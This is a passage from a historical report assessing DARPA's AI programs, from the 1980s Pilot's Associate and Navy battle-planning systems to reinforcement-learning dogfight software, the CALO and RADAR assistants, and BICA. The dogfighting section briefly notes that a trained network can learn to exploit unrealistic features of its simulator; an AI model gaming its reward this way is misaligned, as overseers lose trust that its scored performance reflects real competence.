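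| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| System status | Work out the condition of the aircraft |
| Situation assessment | Work out what was happening outside it |
| Tactics planner | Respond to immediate threats |
| Mission planner | Adjust the plan that the pilot received before takeoff |
| Pilot interface | Connect the pilot with the other four |

Dividing the work this way let teams build the parts separately, but the parts sometimes gave conflicting advice. If an enemy fighter appeared when fuel was low, the tactics planner might recommend a fast, tight turn while the mission planner recommended saving fuel for the flight home. Each could be right by its own rules, and the best advice depended on what the pilot was trying to do.

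A pilot in combat has no time to explain this to a computer. Lockheed's team therefore developed the *plan-and-goal graph*, a kind of map that the software used to infer the pilot's intentions from the pilot's actions. It worked roughly like this:

1. The engineers listed goals a pilot might have, such as surviving an attack or reaching a target.
2. Under each goal they put the plans that could achieve it, and under each plan its smaller goals and steps. The lowest level consisted of actions the computer could detect, such as turning or selecting a weapon.
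3. When the pilot did something, the software searched upward from that action for a plan and a goal that would explain it.
4. If the action fitted the current plan, the software changed nothing. If it fitted only a different plan, the software assumed that the pilot had switched to that one.
5. The other parts of the system then based their advice on the updated plan.

If the pilot turned hard and released flares, for example, the software could infer that the immediate goal was to escape a missile, so advice about the route home could wait. But the software could recognize only plans that the engineers had included, and the same turn might fit several of them.

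### The demonstrations of 1988 and 1989

Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. The Good Science Project reports that the system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares.

The computers needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, so they were six times too slow. Nobody considered this a delay, because much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines available, and the planners expected to move it to parallel computers in about 1990. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, that alone would have closed the gap in about four years.

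In November 1989, Lockheed demonstrated a version that could reason with less reliable sensor data. The team had rewritten some of the programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to newer machines. The Air Force was pleased enough with the first demonstration to ask for a system that could help fly real missions within three years.

### Why it stopped short of the cockpit

By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The remaining problems were mostly in the reasoning, which faster computers could not fix. The software could not recognize certain maneuvers and accurately predict the resulting aircraft positions. This was a serious weakness in software meant to advise pilots in combat, where good advice can become bad within seconds.

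Banks and Lizza wrote that the program "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design", and they named four gaps.

The first problem was reasoning with uncertainty. An if-then rule works well when the computer knows whether the "if" part is true, but a radar contact may be an enemy, a friend or a decoy. The second was modeling the pilot so that the assistant could judge what the pilot wanted and how much help to give. The third was a lack of tools for building such a large system.

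The fourth gap was in checking that such a system was safe and correct. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and the Pilot's Associate had to consider far more than 20. Lockheed tested individual programs, ran simulated battles and planned trials with pilots, but no one had an accepted method for proving that thousands of interacting rules would never produce dangerous advice.

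The way DARPA organized Strategic Computing made these gaps harder to fill. The managers of the Pilot's Associate depended on general research that other managers controlled, and they could not tell those managers what to work on. DARPA paid Texas Instruments to collect useful results from five groups working on eight DARPA programs and build them into later versions of the Pilot's Associate, but the company could only integrate techniques that already existed.

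The Good Science Project argues that the project still served its purpose because it showed researchers which techniques were still missing for a real application. Robert Cooper had wanted applications to drive research this way. The list of gaps was useful, and it is more specific than most explanations of why AI projects fail. But Cooper had also promised Congress an application, and learning why it could not be built was much less than the plan had promised.

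The project also weakens one explanation for the failure of the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Roland and Shiman conclude from that program that applications need support from a military service. The Pilot's Associate had a keen customer, expert users and companies willing to share the cost, and it still fell short of its goals.

### The Army's helicopter version

The Army took up the idea in the 1990s with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million program led by Boeing. Miller and Hannen (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, explain how it built on the Air Force's work. The engineers wanted the computer to behave like a capable human colleague who sometimes takes the initiative but usually follows the pilot's lead.

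Before takeoff, the software received a network of the mission's tasks. During the flight, it compared the crew's actions with this network. If the crew suddenly began evasive maneuvers and turned a weapon to one side, the software could infer that the helicopter was under fire, even if its sensors had not detected the gunfire. It then changed the displays to suit the new task, for example by replacing navigation symbols with information about the threat.

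The crew could also correct the computer's guesses using four small buttons, which showed the mission phase and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the software. Pressing a button let the crew replace what it showed. This sensibly addressed a weakness of the earlier system, since a wrong guess about the pilot's intentions does less harm if the pilot can see it.

The engineers also had an easier problem in some respects. Army helicopter crews train in standard procedures for most situations, so their next task is often predictable.

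Four two-person crews tested the system in a simulator in early 1998. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) describes a comparison from the same program, in which four crews flew with basic and advanced equipment. The advanced version had additional equipment and longer-range sensors, so any improvement could have come from those rather than from the assistant. DARPA had planned a different comparison in 1983, with and without an assistant.

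Boeing (1998) announced the system's first flight in a prototype Apache attack helicopter. The system included voice recognition and software that combined data from different sources. Boeing (1999) reported two months of flight tests in Arizona. Ramon Lopez, writing in Flight International in 2000, reported more than 91 flights in total and said that the Army wanted to install the system in a batch of 218 Apaches from 2007.

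StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* reported in November 2004 that the Army was ready to begin. As with the Army's robot vehicles, such plans are weak evidence that the Army adopted the system. The flight tests show that the prototype worked, but not that Apache crews came to rely on it.

Some of the ideas also moved into industry. *Abnormal Situation Management* describes a $16.6 million project by Honeywell, two software companies and the seven largest US petrochemical companies. Honeywell intended to use lessons from both pilot assistants to help plant operators deal with emergencies.

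### ALIAS and the empty Black Hawk

DARPA returned to cockpit automation in 2014 with ALIAS (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System). The goal was a removable kit that could fly an existing aircraft from takeoff to landing, even if something went wrong, so that the aircraft would need fewer crew members.

Aurora Flight Sciences put a robot arm in the copilot's seat, with cameras to read the instruments. In 2017 this system landed a Boeing 737 in a simulator. The helicopter maker Sikorsky instead connected its software directly to the aircraft's controls. In February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with Sikorsky's system flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board.

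ALIAS did more of the routine flying than the Pilot's Associate was meant to do, but it dealt much less with tactics. Flying a planned route safely is easier to specify and test than advising a pilot in combat. In October 2024, DARPA gave Sikorsky $6 million to install the system in a newer Army Black Hawk for further trials.

### Learning to dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which began in 2019, focused on dogfighting, or close combat between aircraft. Its managers chose dogfighting partly to find out whether pilots would trust a computer with a difficult and dangerous task. Their longer-term goal was for a pilot to command several uncrewed aircraft while software maneuvered each one.

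In August 2020, eight teams entered their software in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds in a simulator.

Heron used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. A neural network receives the speeds and positions of both aircraft and moves the controls, at first almost at random. The simulator gives it points for things such as getting behind the opponent and deducts points for crashing or being hit. The training software then adjusts the network to make high-scoring moves more likely, and the process repeats over an enormous number of fights.

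The network tries to maximize a total of the form:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the points it receives at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count a little less. Because they still count, the network can learn to give up a good position now for a better one several seconds later.

Training a neural network in a simulator avoids much of the work that slowed the Pilot's Associate. Nobody has to interview pilots and turn each tactic into a rule, and the network can find tactics that its programmers did not think of. But engineers still have to decide what earns points, and a network can learn to exploit unrealistic features of the simulator.

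The conditions of the contest favored the computer. The software always knew exactly where its opponent was, and the aircraft had only guns. Heron's program often attacked head-on, closer than Air Force safety rules allow in training because of the risk of collision. The 5–0 score therefore shows that the software had very fast and accurate control in a simplified fight, but not that it was a better combat pilot overall.

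### From the simulator to an F-16

In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying programs of this kind in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over but did not need to during the dogfights.

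The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. They had to add safety limits and training rules that the simulated contest lacked, and to correct for differences between the simulator and the real aircraft.

DARPA met the goal it set in March 2021 of holding dogfights with full-size aircraft in late 2023 and 2024. The result was better than promised, because the plan called for the L-39, a jet trainer slower than the X-62A that was used. DARPA has not said which side won. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during mock combat while reporters watched. His flight confirmed that the software could fly the aircraft, but not that it could beat good pilots.

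A follow-up DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is developing software for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. The software has to deal with incomplete and possibly misleading sensor data, one of the problems the Pilot's Associate failed to solve.

The Air Force has continued with its own projects. In one, Have Remy, software flew an F-16 through missile-evasion maneuvers in 2025 with two people on board, according to Aerospace America. The Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters, and the first two designs flew in August and October 2025. As of 2026, these are still test programs, and software does not fly US fighters in combat.

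### Scoring the original goal

The 1983 plan ran to 1993, so that is the latest reasonable deadline for the Pilot's Associate. The verdicts below include the Army's helicopter version as a successor.

| Goal | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from its own pilot and share lessons with other assistants | Not among the demonstrated abilities; methods for modeling pilots were inadequate | Miss |
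| Take spoken commands in the cockpit | Pilots tested a separate 200-word recognizer in F-16s by 1987; the Army's assistant included voice recognition | Partial |
| Detect faults in the aircraft | Handled a stuck fuel valve in simulation | Partial |
| Track and interpret threats | Worked in simulation, but could not recognize some maneuvers | Partial |
| Revise the mission plan | Worked in simulation in 1988, at a sixth of the necessary speed | Partial |
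| Operate in a research aircraft | The Army's version flew in 1998 | Partial |
| Improve combat performance in a test with and without it | The fighter version never reached a combat range | Miss |

The 1998 flight came 15 years after the plan, which had allowed ten at most. The slip ratio is therefore at least 1.5, much better than the ratios for the driverless scout vehicle. However, the test flights used a helicopter, while the plan had called for an assistant that could keep up with combat between jets.

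The Pilot's Associate partly succeeded as a demonstration but missed its goal as a working capability, because no version is known to have done all these jobs reliably in combat aircraft. Pilots have since received some of the help DARPA promised, but through separate, narrower systems. For example, the F-35 combines data from its sensors into one picture, and since 2014 software in many F-16s has briefly taken control to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground.

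The dogfights of 2020 and 2023 do not change these verdicts. A program that flies the aircraft itself does not need to work out what the pilot intends, explain its advice or avoid interrupting at a bad moment. It is also much easier to train, because a simulator can score millions of dogfights automatically. Advice is harder to score because its value depends on how the pilot responds to it, and no pilot can fly a million practice missions.

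## Why did a battle-planning system succeed while the general expert system failed?

The Pilot's Associate never reached the cockpit, even though it had an eager customer. Battle management, the third military application in Strategic Computing, relied on the same kind of software, but the Navy was routinely using part of it by 1987. DARPA's attempt to build a general expert system that could work in almost any field failed. Computing power grew roughly as fast as DARPA had hoped, so it does not explain the difference.

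### Planning for the Pacific Fleet

DARPA originally planned a system to serve one carrier group. It soon divided the work into separate programs for a fleet headquarters, a carrier and the Army.

The fleet program at Pearl Harbor was supposed to have five expert systems. The first, FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System), kept track of which ships were ready for duty and helped the staff assign them. If a ship broke down, for example, the staff had to find a replacement that was close enough, had the right equipment and was not needed more elsewhere.

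Al Brandenstein, who ran the program for DARPA, had the system tested in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters. According to the Good Science Project, the room received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers and technicians tried each version and told the developers what to fix.

The computers arrived in 1985, and the test room was ready in March 1986. FRESH followed in June, and the developers demonstrated it successfully two months later. By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, FRESH could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. Officers could type their questions in ordinary English, using BBN's IRUS.

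The Navy's routine use of FRESH is better evidence that the system was useful than the tenfold saving in time, which does not show that the fleet made better decisions. The Navy had its own operations to run and little reason to keep using a useless system for DARPA's sake. Of all the applications planned in 1983, FRESH was the one most clearly adopted by a military service.

The job also suited an expert system. Most of the information was already in the fleet's records, and an officer could check a suggestion before any ship moved, while a pilot might have only seconds to check one. The suitability of the job probably mattered more than the Navy's enthusiasm, because the Air Force was just as keen on the Pilot's Associate.

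### The system on the carrier

Carnegie Mellon University developed the carrier version, building on work that Allen Newell and others had begun in the 1970s. The Navy installed it on the USS Carl Vinson in early 1986 and found it useful in fleet exercises that May. An improved version went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific later that year but was still too slow to keep up with events.

Secrecy made development awkward because the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearances, and many did not want them. They had to guess what information the Navy would need and test their software on invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, which added the real knowledge. The laboratory removed all the secret material before sending the system back, so the researchers could not see how the Navy was using it.

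### What the Navy did not get

FRESH did only a small part of what DARPA had promised. In the 1983 plan, the battle-management system was to predict what the enemy intended and explain its reasoning. It would then propose responses, simulate their likely outcomes and turn the commander's choice into an operation plan. After each phase of the battle, it would revise its rules based on what had happened.

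| Part of the goal | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate in speech and ordinary English | Typed questions worked by 1986 | Partial |
| Show the state of friendly and enemy forces | FRESH monitored the readiness of the Navy's own ships | Partial |
| Forecast enemy intentions | No working version known | Miss |
| Simulate and compare options | A later system, CASES, compared campaign strategies | Partial |
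| Write the operation plan and track its progress | No working version known | Miss |
| Revise its own rules after each phase | No working version known | Miss |

Work on CASES began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and the other three expert systems had not been started by then. The missing parts were also the hardest, because an enemy commander's intentions are not on record the way a ship's fuel and repairs are, and the enemy may be trying to mislead.

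The Army's version had a simpler target, to cut the time a corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. It joined Strategic Computing after 1983, when DARPA's managers had a better idea of what the technology could do. Roland and Shiman think this is why the later applications came closer to what was promised. The success of one of them is therefore weaker evidence that the original forecasts were sound.

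### Did DART repay 30 years of AI spending?

People often cite another planning system, DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), as proof that DARPA's AI research produced useful results. DART helped the US military schedule the movement of troops and equipment during the 1991 Gulf War. It could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and planners could use it to produce a plan in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods.

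The best-known version of the claim is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. They report that DARPA said this one application had more than paid back its 30-year investment in AI. The claim therefore comes from the agency that made the investment. Their source on DART itself is a 1994 chapter by Stephen Cross and Edward Walker, who had both worked on the program. Some popular accounts have since added that DART saved billions of dollars, or have confused it with the Navy's battle-management system.

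A rough calculation shows how much DART would have had to save. Roland and Shiman report that annual funding for DARPA's main AI program rose from $14 million to $44 million when Strategic Computing began. Suppose DARPA spent the lower amount every year from 1963 to 1983 and the higher amount from 1984 to 1990:

21 × $14 million + 7 × $44 million ≈ $600 million

This estimate is probably too high, because the early budgets were smaller and the later ones were cut. But even $600 million would be only about 1 percent of the cost of the Gulf War, so the claim is not absurd. Moving an army halfway around the world is expensive, and better schedules can save a lot.

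The repayment claim still requires an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost without DART, which DARPA's statement does not provide. It is unclear how much of any saving came from AI, since DART also gave planners a modern database and graphical displays. The evidence supports calling DART a valuable system that the military used in a war, but DARPA's statement is the only support for the repayment claim.

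### The general expert system

FRESH and DART each did one kind of job, while DARPA wanted the general expert system to be a ready-made program that developers could use for any subject by adding the relevant knowledge.

This idea had some basis. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis. They then removed its medical knowledge and kept the part that did the reasoning. The result, EMYCIN, was a *shell* that other developers could fill with their own rules.

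DARPA's target was a system with 30,000 rules that could run 12,000 rules per second. That was 15 times as many rules as a typical system had in 1983, and at least 120 times the speed. In simulations, the system was supposed to run up to five times faster than real time.

The speed was the easier part to achieve, and by the late 1980s it was no longer the main obstacle. The planners noted that running one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 50,000 instructions per rule, 12,000 rules per second would require 600 million instructions per second. By 1988, the Connection Machine, a parallel computer funded by DARPA, could do several billion calculations per second on large problems. The comparison is rough, because rules are harder to divide among processors than arithmetic and the planners expected future rules to be more complex.

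### Why large rule sets became unmanageable

One problem was how much work it took to write the rules. MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years. At the same rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, and most of the work would have to be done again for each new subject. Better software could speed up the typing and checking, but someone still had to get experts to explain what they knew.

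The rules also affected one another. A set of 2,000 rules contains about 2 million pairs, and a set of 30,000 contains about 450 million. Most pairs never conflict, but adding a rule can make the system fail on a problem it used to solve. For example, a rule to send the nearest ship may work well until someone adds a rule to hold back ships that are low on fuel. The developers then need another rule to decide which of the two takes priority, and that rule may cause errors in other cases.

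By the late 1980s, Digital Equipment's system for configuring computers had roughly 10,000 rules, and the company's staff had to change a large share of them every year as its products changed. A big rule set could be worthwhile in a narrow field, but people who understood it had to maintain it constantly.

Planning was also difficult because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If there are ten choices at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Good rules can eliminate many of the choices, but someone has to find those rules.

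Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led one of DARPA's two main projects on general expert systems, gradually lowered his expectations. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he described the goal as 10,000 rules or more. In his revision for the 1992 edition, he made no prediction about speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to organize knowledge so that a system could grow without becoming unintelligible.

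### What happened to IntelliCorp and Teknowledge

DARPA advertised for expert-system proposals in February 1984 and received 50. It chose two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, for the general tool. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had built the first expert system, had helped found both. IntelliCorp had started by selling biologists access to a program for planning gene-cloning experiments.

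| | IntelliCorp | Teknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | $1.29 million | $1.81 million |
| Product | Extension of KEE, a shell it already sold | ABE, a new framework for combining programs |
| Result | A prototype, parts of which went into KEE | Late and incomplete, with some use in military prototypes |
| Later business | Mostly custom systems | Mostly consulting and custom software |

The specifications for IntelliCorp's tool were extremely ambitious. It was supposed to plan, explain its conclusions, compare hypothetical situations and determine on its own when a shortcut was safe. Researchers had tried each of these features separately, but nobody had combined them in one program.

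DARPA renewed both contracts in 1986. The following year, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the agency's computing office. He summoned the contractors one by one to a hotel dining hall and gave each at most 15 minutes to justify their funding. Schwartz thought expert systems owed their success to clever programming for particular tasks, not to any general principle of intelligence. He said pursuing AI with existing methods was like trying to row to the moon.

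Schwartz let the contracts continue but made clear that DARPA would not renew them again and might not pay them in full, which partly excuses the companies' failure. IntelliCorp's research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987 to look for steadier funding, and the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the system without making the parts fit together. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted software in the widely used language C, but DARPA's second contract did not cover the cost of converting it.

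More money might have produced better products, but it would not have supplied the missing theory. Hayes-Roth accepted responsibility for ABE's failure and concluded that developers would still have to use their own intelligence to combine the parts of such systems. By the program's end, military projects relied mostly on software written for one purpose, like FRESH.

### The computing targets

The hardware did much better. The 1983 plan set numerical targets for processing speed, parallel computers, and making radiation-resistant chips from gallium arsenide.

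| Target | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processor running 1 billion operations per second | 1986 | Warp, built for this job, reached about a tenth of that; the Connection Machine passed it by 1988 | Partial |
| Signal processor running 1 trillion operations per second | "By the end of a decade" | A general supercomputer reached it in late 1996 | Partial |
| Parallel computers with 1,000 processors | End of the program | The 1987 Connection Machine had about 65,000 very simple ones | Hit |
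| Gallium arsenide production lines making 100 wafers a week | Early in the program | DARPA handed the work to the missile-defense office | Open |

If the Connection Machine counts, the first target has a slip ratio of 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. However, the Connection Machine was not a specialized signal processor. Carnegie Mellon's Warp was one, and its successor was designed to reach a billion operations per second, but the successor's first prototype did not run until about 1990.

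The deadline for the trillion-operation computer is ambiguous. If the planners meant ten years after 1983, the slip ratio is 13 ÷ 10, or 1.3, which is just within the limit. If they meant 1990, it is 13 ÷ 7, or about 1.9. The computer that reached the target belonged to the Department of Energy, but DARPA had supported Intel's earlier parallel machines, so I would give DARPA only partial credit.

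DARPA's gallium arsenide program is hard to judge because the agency gave it up so early. The material later became common in radar and mobile phones, while silicon remained the standard for computer processors.

DARPA also misjudged which computers AI researchers would need. It planned to buy 25 to 40 LISP machines a year (computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI) and to develop versions ten times faster. Ordinary workstations soon overtook LISP machines, and the market for them collapsed in the late 1980s.

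### How much computing did a driverless vehicle need?

The plan gives two estimates of the computing speed needed for the Autonomous Land Vehicle's vision system. The section on the vehicle gives 10 to 100 billion operations per second for driving at up to 60 km/h, while the section on computer vision gives one trillion operations per second for the project's long-range objectives.

The lower estimate roughly matches a calculation based on the university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for each meter it traveled. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h covers almost 17 meters per second, so it would need about 15,000 times as much computing power. If the robot's computer ran a million instructions per second, which was typical of university machines at the time, the vehicle would need about 15 billion per second. More complicated scenes would require more.

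The higher estimate came with a doubtful calculation. The planners wrote that existing computers ran at less than 100 million operations per second and that reaching a trillion would require a millionfold improvement. But a trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million. A millionfold improvement would be needed only if they started from a computer as slow as the robot's.

Later vehicles give some idea of which estimate was closer. The speeds below for Stanley and Boss are rough estimates based on their processors.

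| Estimate or vehicle | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| The plan's estimate for the vehicle | 10–100 billion |
| The plan's estimate for computer vision | 1 trillion |
| Stanley, winner of the 2005 desert race | About 10–20 billion |
| Boss, winner of the 2007 city race | About 40–100 billion |
| Tesla's driver-assistance computer of 2019 | 144 trillion |

Stanley and Boss were both within the lower range, but they relied heavily on laser scanners and did not have to find military targets. Tesla's figure counts very simple operations suited to neural networks, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Even allowing for that, a car that relies mainly on cameras and neural networks uses far more computing power than the planners of 1983 expected.

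At the other extreme, one of Carnegie Mellon's later Navlab vehicles followed roads using a laptop that was unrelated to Strategic Computing and hundreds of times slower than even the plan's lower estimate. The computing a vehicle needs therefore depends heavily on the method and the task, and DARPA could not forecast it reliably before anyone knew which method would work.

### Could later methods use the hardware?

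By the late 1980s, DARPA had much faster computers but few AI programs that could take advantage of them. Stephen Squires found that machines intended for AI were also good at numerical work, which suited his plans for scientific computing. In 1993, Congress's auditors criticized DARPA for emphasizing hardware when software was "too primitive to make massively parallel processing systems useful".

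Defenders of the program can reply that the computers were simply early. Neural networks later made excellent use of parallel hardware, because training them consists largely of multiplications and additions that many processors can do at once. They also avoid much of the work of writing rules. The 1983 plan called for systems that could take in knowledge directly from text and data, which is close to how large language models learn.

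This reply is convincing for image recognition. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a computer running a trillion operations per second could do in about six days at full speed. The supercomputer of 1996 could therefore have trained a similar network within weeks, even well below full speed. Researchers at the time lacked enough labeled images and some of the techniques for training such networks.

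DARPA's planners were right that machine intelligence would need much faster computers, but for language they greatly underestimated how much faster. They had estimated that understanding language for battle management would need only a billion operations per second. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or about 10,000 years of computing at a trillion operations per second.

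## What did the programs for learning and brain-like machines deliver?

Strategic Computing's expert systems contained only the knowledge that people had written into them. From 2002, DARPA paid for several attempts to build machines that would learn from their users, from a teacher or by working like a brain. The results included useful military software, a very efficient chip and the research behind Apple's Siri. No program delivered the general learner or the brain-sized computer in its plan.

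### An assistant for the office

In November 2002, DARPA's *Cognitive Information Processing Technology* (2002) invited proposals for "An Enduring, Personalized, Cognitive Assistant", software that would help an office worker as a good secretary does. It had to learn over months or years by watching its user and taking advice, explain its reasoning, and cope with unexpected events. DARPA hoped it would eventually learn an office procedure by reading the document that described it.

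Bidders had to propose their own milestones, but DARPA gave an example of what it had in mind:

| Months | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| 12 | Schedule simple meetings and find events in email and voicemail |
| 24 | Take simple advice and infer some of the user's preferences |
| 36 | Hold a conversation, prepare material before meetings and solve unforeseen problems |

The list for month 36 also included "non-annoyance of the user". These were illustrations, so this report gives them no verdicts, but they show how fast DARPA thought the work might go.

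The program became Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). In July 2003, DARPA awarded $22 million to the research institute SRI and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the first phase of two five-year contracts (DARPA, 2003). SRI's system was CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), and Carnegie Mellon's was RADAR. SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the institute's history, puts the cost at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers involved.

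The military goal went beyond managing calendars. Command centers needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers, and DARPA's program web page, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, suggested that successful assistants "could eliminate the need for large command staffs".

### How CALO learned

CALO was a collection of programs, each with its own job. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, describes the one that arranged meetings:

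1. The user typed a request, such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim".
2. The software turned this into a set of conditions, any of which it could relax if no time suited everyone.
3. It searched for schedules that came close to meeting the conditions, including some that moved existing meetings.
4. It typically showed the user ten options, mixing the best ones with some that were quite different.
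5. When the user chose one, the software compared it with the options the user had passed over and adjusted its estimate of what the user liked.

The next list of options reflected the new estimate. The user taught the system by using it, so nobody had to write a rule saying that Kim disliked early meetings.

### The test with and without learning

DARPA wanted proof that the learning itself helped. DARPA's *Cognitive Information Processing Technology* (2003) invited bids for an independent evaluator to check the systems every year until 2008. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2017) explains how the test worked for the meeting scheduler in years two to four.

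The evaluator first gave the developers about 60 question templates. One asked the system to rank several time slots by how well they suited a particular meeting. Volunteers then used CALO for a week. Afterwards, the evaluator chose some of the templates (nine in the second year) and wrote three specific questions from each. Two versions of CALO answered the questions, one that kept what it had learned during the week and one that had its learning removed.

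This was a good design, because ordinary improvements to the software would raise both scores and leave the gap between them as a measure of learning. But the scoring had flaws. For ranking questions, the score was:

score = 2 × (τ + 1)

Here τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A ranking unrelated to the correct one has a τ of 0, so it still earned 2 points out of 4.

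Questions with two possible answers had a similar problem. If the version without learning always answered A, and A was correct half the time, it would have an even chance of getting at least two of its three questions right. It would then score at least 67 percent, which was above the target for the version with learning.

Both flaws made the benefit of learning look smaller than it was. But the developers knew the templates in advance and built the system to answer them, and the volunteers worked for SRI. The evaluator and DARPA's monitors accepted the results as valid, but a better answer about a meeting time does not show that CALO saved anyone work. Yorke-Smith, who had worked on the scheduler, later wrote that the evaluation had focused too little on whether the system was useful and easy to use.

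### A better test at Carnegie Mellon

The RADAR team came closer to measuring usefulness. In *The RADAR Test Methodology*, Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2006) asked 95 people to fix the plans for a four-day conference that had lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. Each person had two hours to rearrange the schedule, update the website and write a briefing, while handling 107 emails, 42 of them irrelevant. The schedule counted for two thirds of the score.

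| Tools | People | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 29 | 0.507 |
| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.534 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.633 |

People who had the full system scored about 25 percent higher than those with ordinary software, and learning accounted for almost four fifths of the gain. This result, from the program's third year, is good evidence that machine learning helped with a realistic task.

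The smaller gain, from RADAR without learning, could easily have been chance (p = 0.088). The team had tested the ordinary software several months before the two versions of RADAR. People also found the ordinary software easier to use than RADAR. Only 28 percent of those using RADAR with learning wrote the briefing, compared with 56 percent of those using the version without learning.

The team planned a harder comparison for the fourth year, between people using RADAR and people who had ordinary software and a human assistant. That would have tested the program's ambition to replace a command staff, which goes far beyond beating an email program by 25 percent.

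### What Siri took from CALO

SRI turned its work on assistants into a company, Siri, in 2007. One of the founders was Adam Cheyer, who was a program director at SRI when he was interviewed about CALO for MIT Technology Review's *software that learns from users* (2007). Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

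The company took people and experience from SRI, along with the design idea that an assistant should work out what a user wants and then call on other services to do it. It left out most of PAL's learning. Early Siri answered spoken requests in a limited set of subjects that its engineers had prepared, such as restaurants, weather and reminders, and it learned little from watching its owner, which had been the purpose of PAL.

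Siri counts as a successful spin-off, but not as evidence that DARPA reached its goal. A program meant to build a phone assistant might have cost much less than $150 million. CALO's meeting scheduler also led to a calendar app called Tempo, which Salesforce bought in 2015 and shut down.

Military adoption was narrower. DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)* reports that the Army integrated parts of the technology into Command Post of the Future, a system that combines data from several sources in one display. The Army put the technology to real use, but it still has large command staffs.

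### The abilities of a two-year-old

PAL's researchers could use any method that worked. Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which began in 2005, required designs based on psychology and the structure of the brain. The blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009) reproduces part of the solicitation, in which the ultimate goal was computer models that could "approach human cognitive performance in a wide range of situations". An appendix listed about 400 functions of the human brain, including creativity, frustration and learning about tastes.

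The first phase produced only designs. It ran from October 2005 to about November 2006, according to *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reports that eight teams took part. The University of Maryland team wanted to build an agent with many of a child's abilities, so it planned to give the agent little built-in knowledge at the start.

DARPA also paid for a way to test the machines. Mueller, in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), describes a plan that used a typical two-year-old as the standard. It had three parts:

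- **Challenge scenarios:** complex problems that needed many abilities at once, so that a set of narrow programs could not solve them.
- **Cognitive decathlon:** about 20 smaller tasks in vision, navigation, handling objects, memory, language and basic movement.
- **Biological checks:** comparisons between the machine's inner workings and those of a brain.

In one task, the machine would hear "Find the target" and have to reach a red light in a room full of obstacles, moving some of them if necessary. In others, it would copy a person's movements or learn the names of objects. At first it would only have to do as well as the child, but later it would also have to show the same patterns of performance, including typical mistakes.

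Mueller thought AI could meet this toddler standard within five years. The standard was more demanding than it looked, because two-year-olds can climb, catch a ball, find hidden objects and answer questions, and no machine of the time could do all of that.

In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (2008), Simpson and Twardy pointed out that the tasks barely covered reading, arithmetic or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They also cited a 960-line program that got average human scores on several IQ tests. Its scores show why BICA needed the challenge scenarios as well as a list of separate tasks.

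### Why BICA ended

None of this testing took place. In March 2007, *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007) reported that DARPA had dropped the second phase, which would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. The design phase had cost about $9.5 million. Some participants had heard only rumors of the cancellation, and Route Fifty still reported in August that the second phase was under way.

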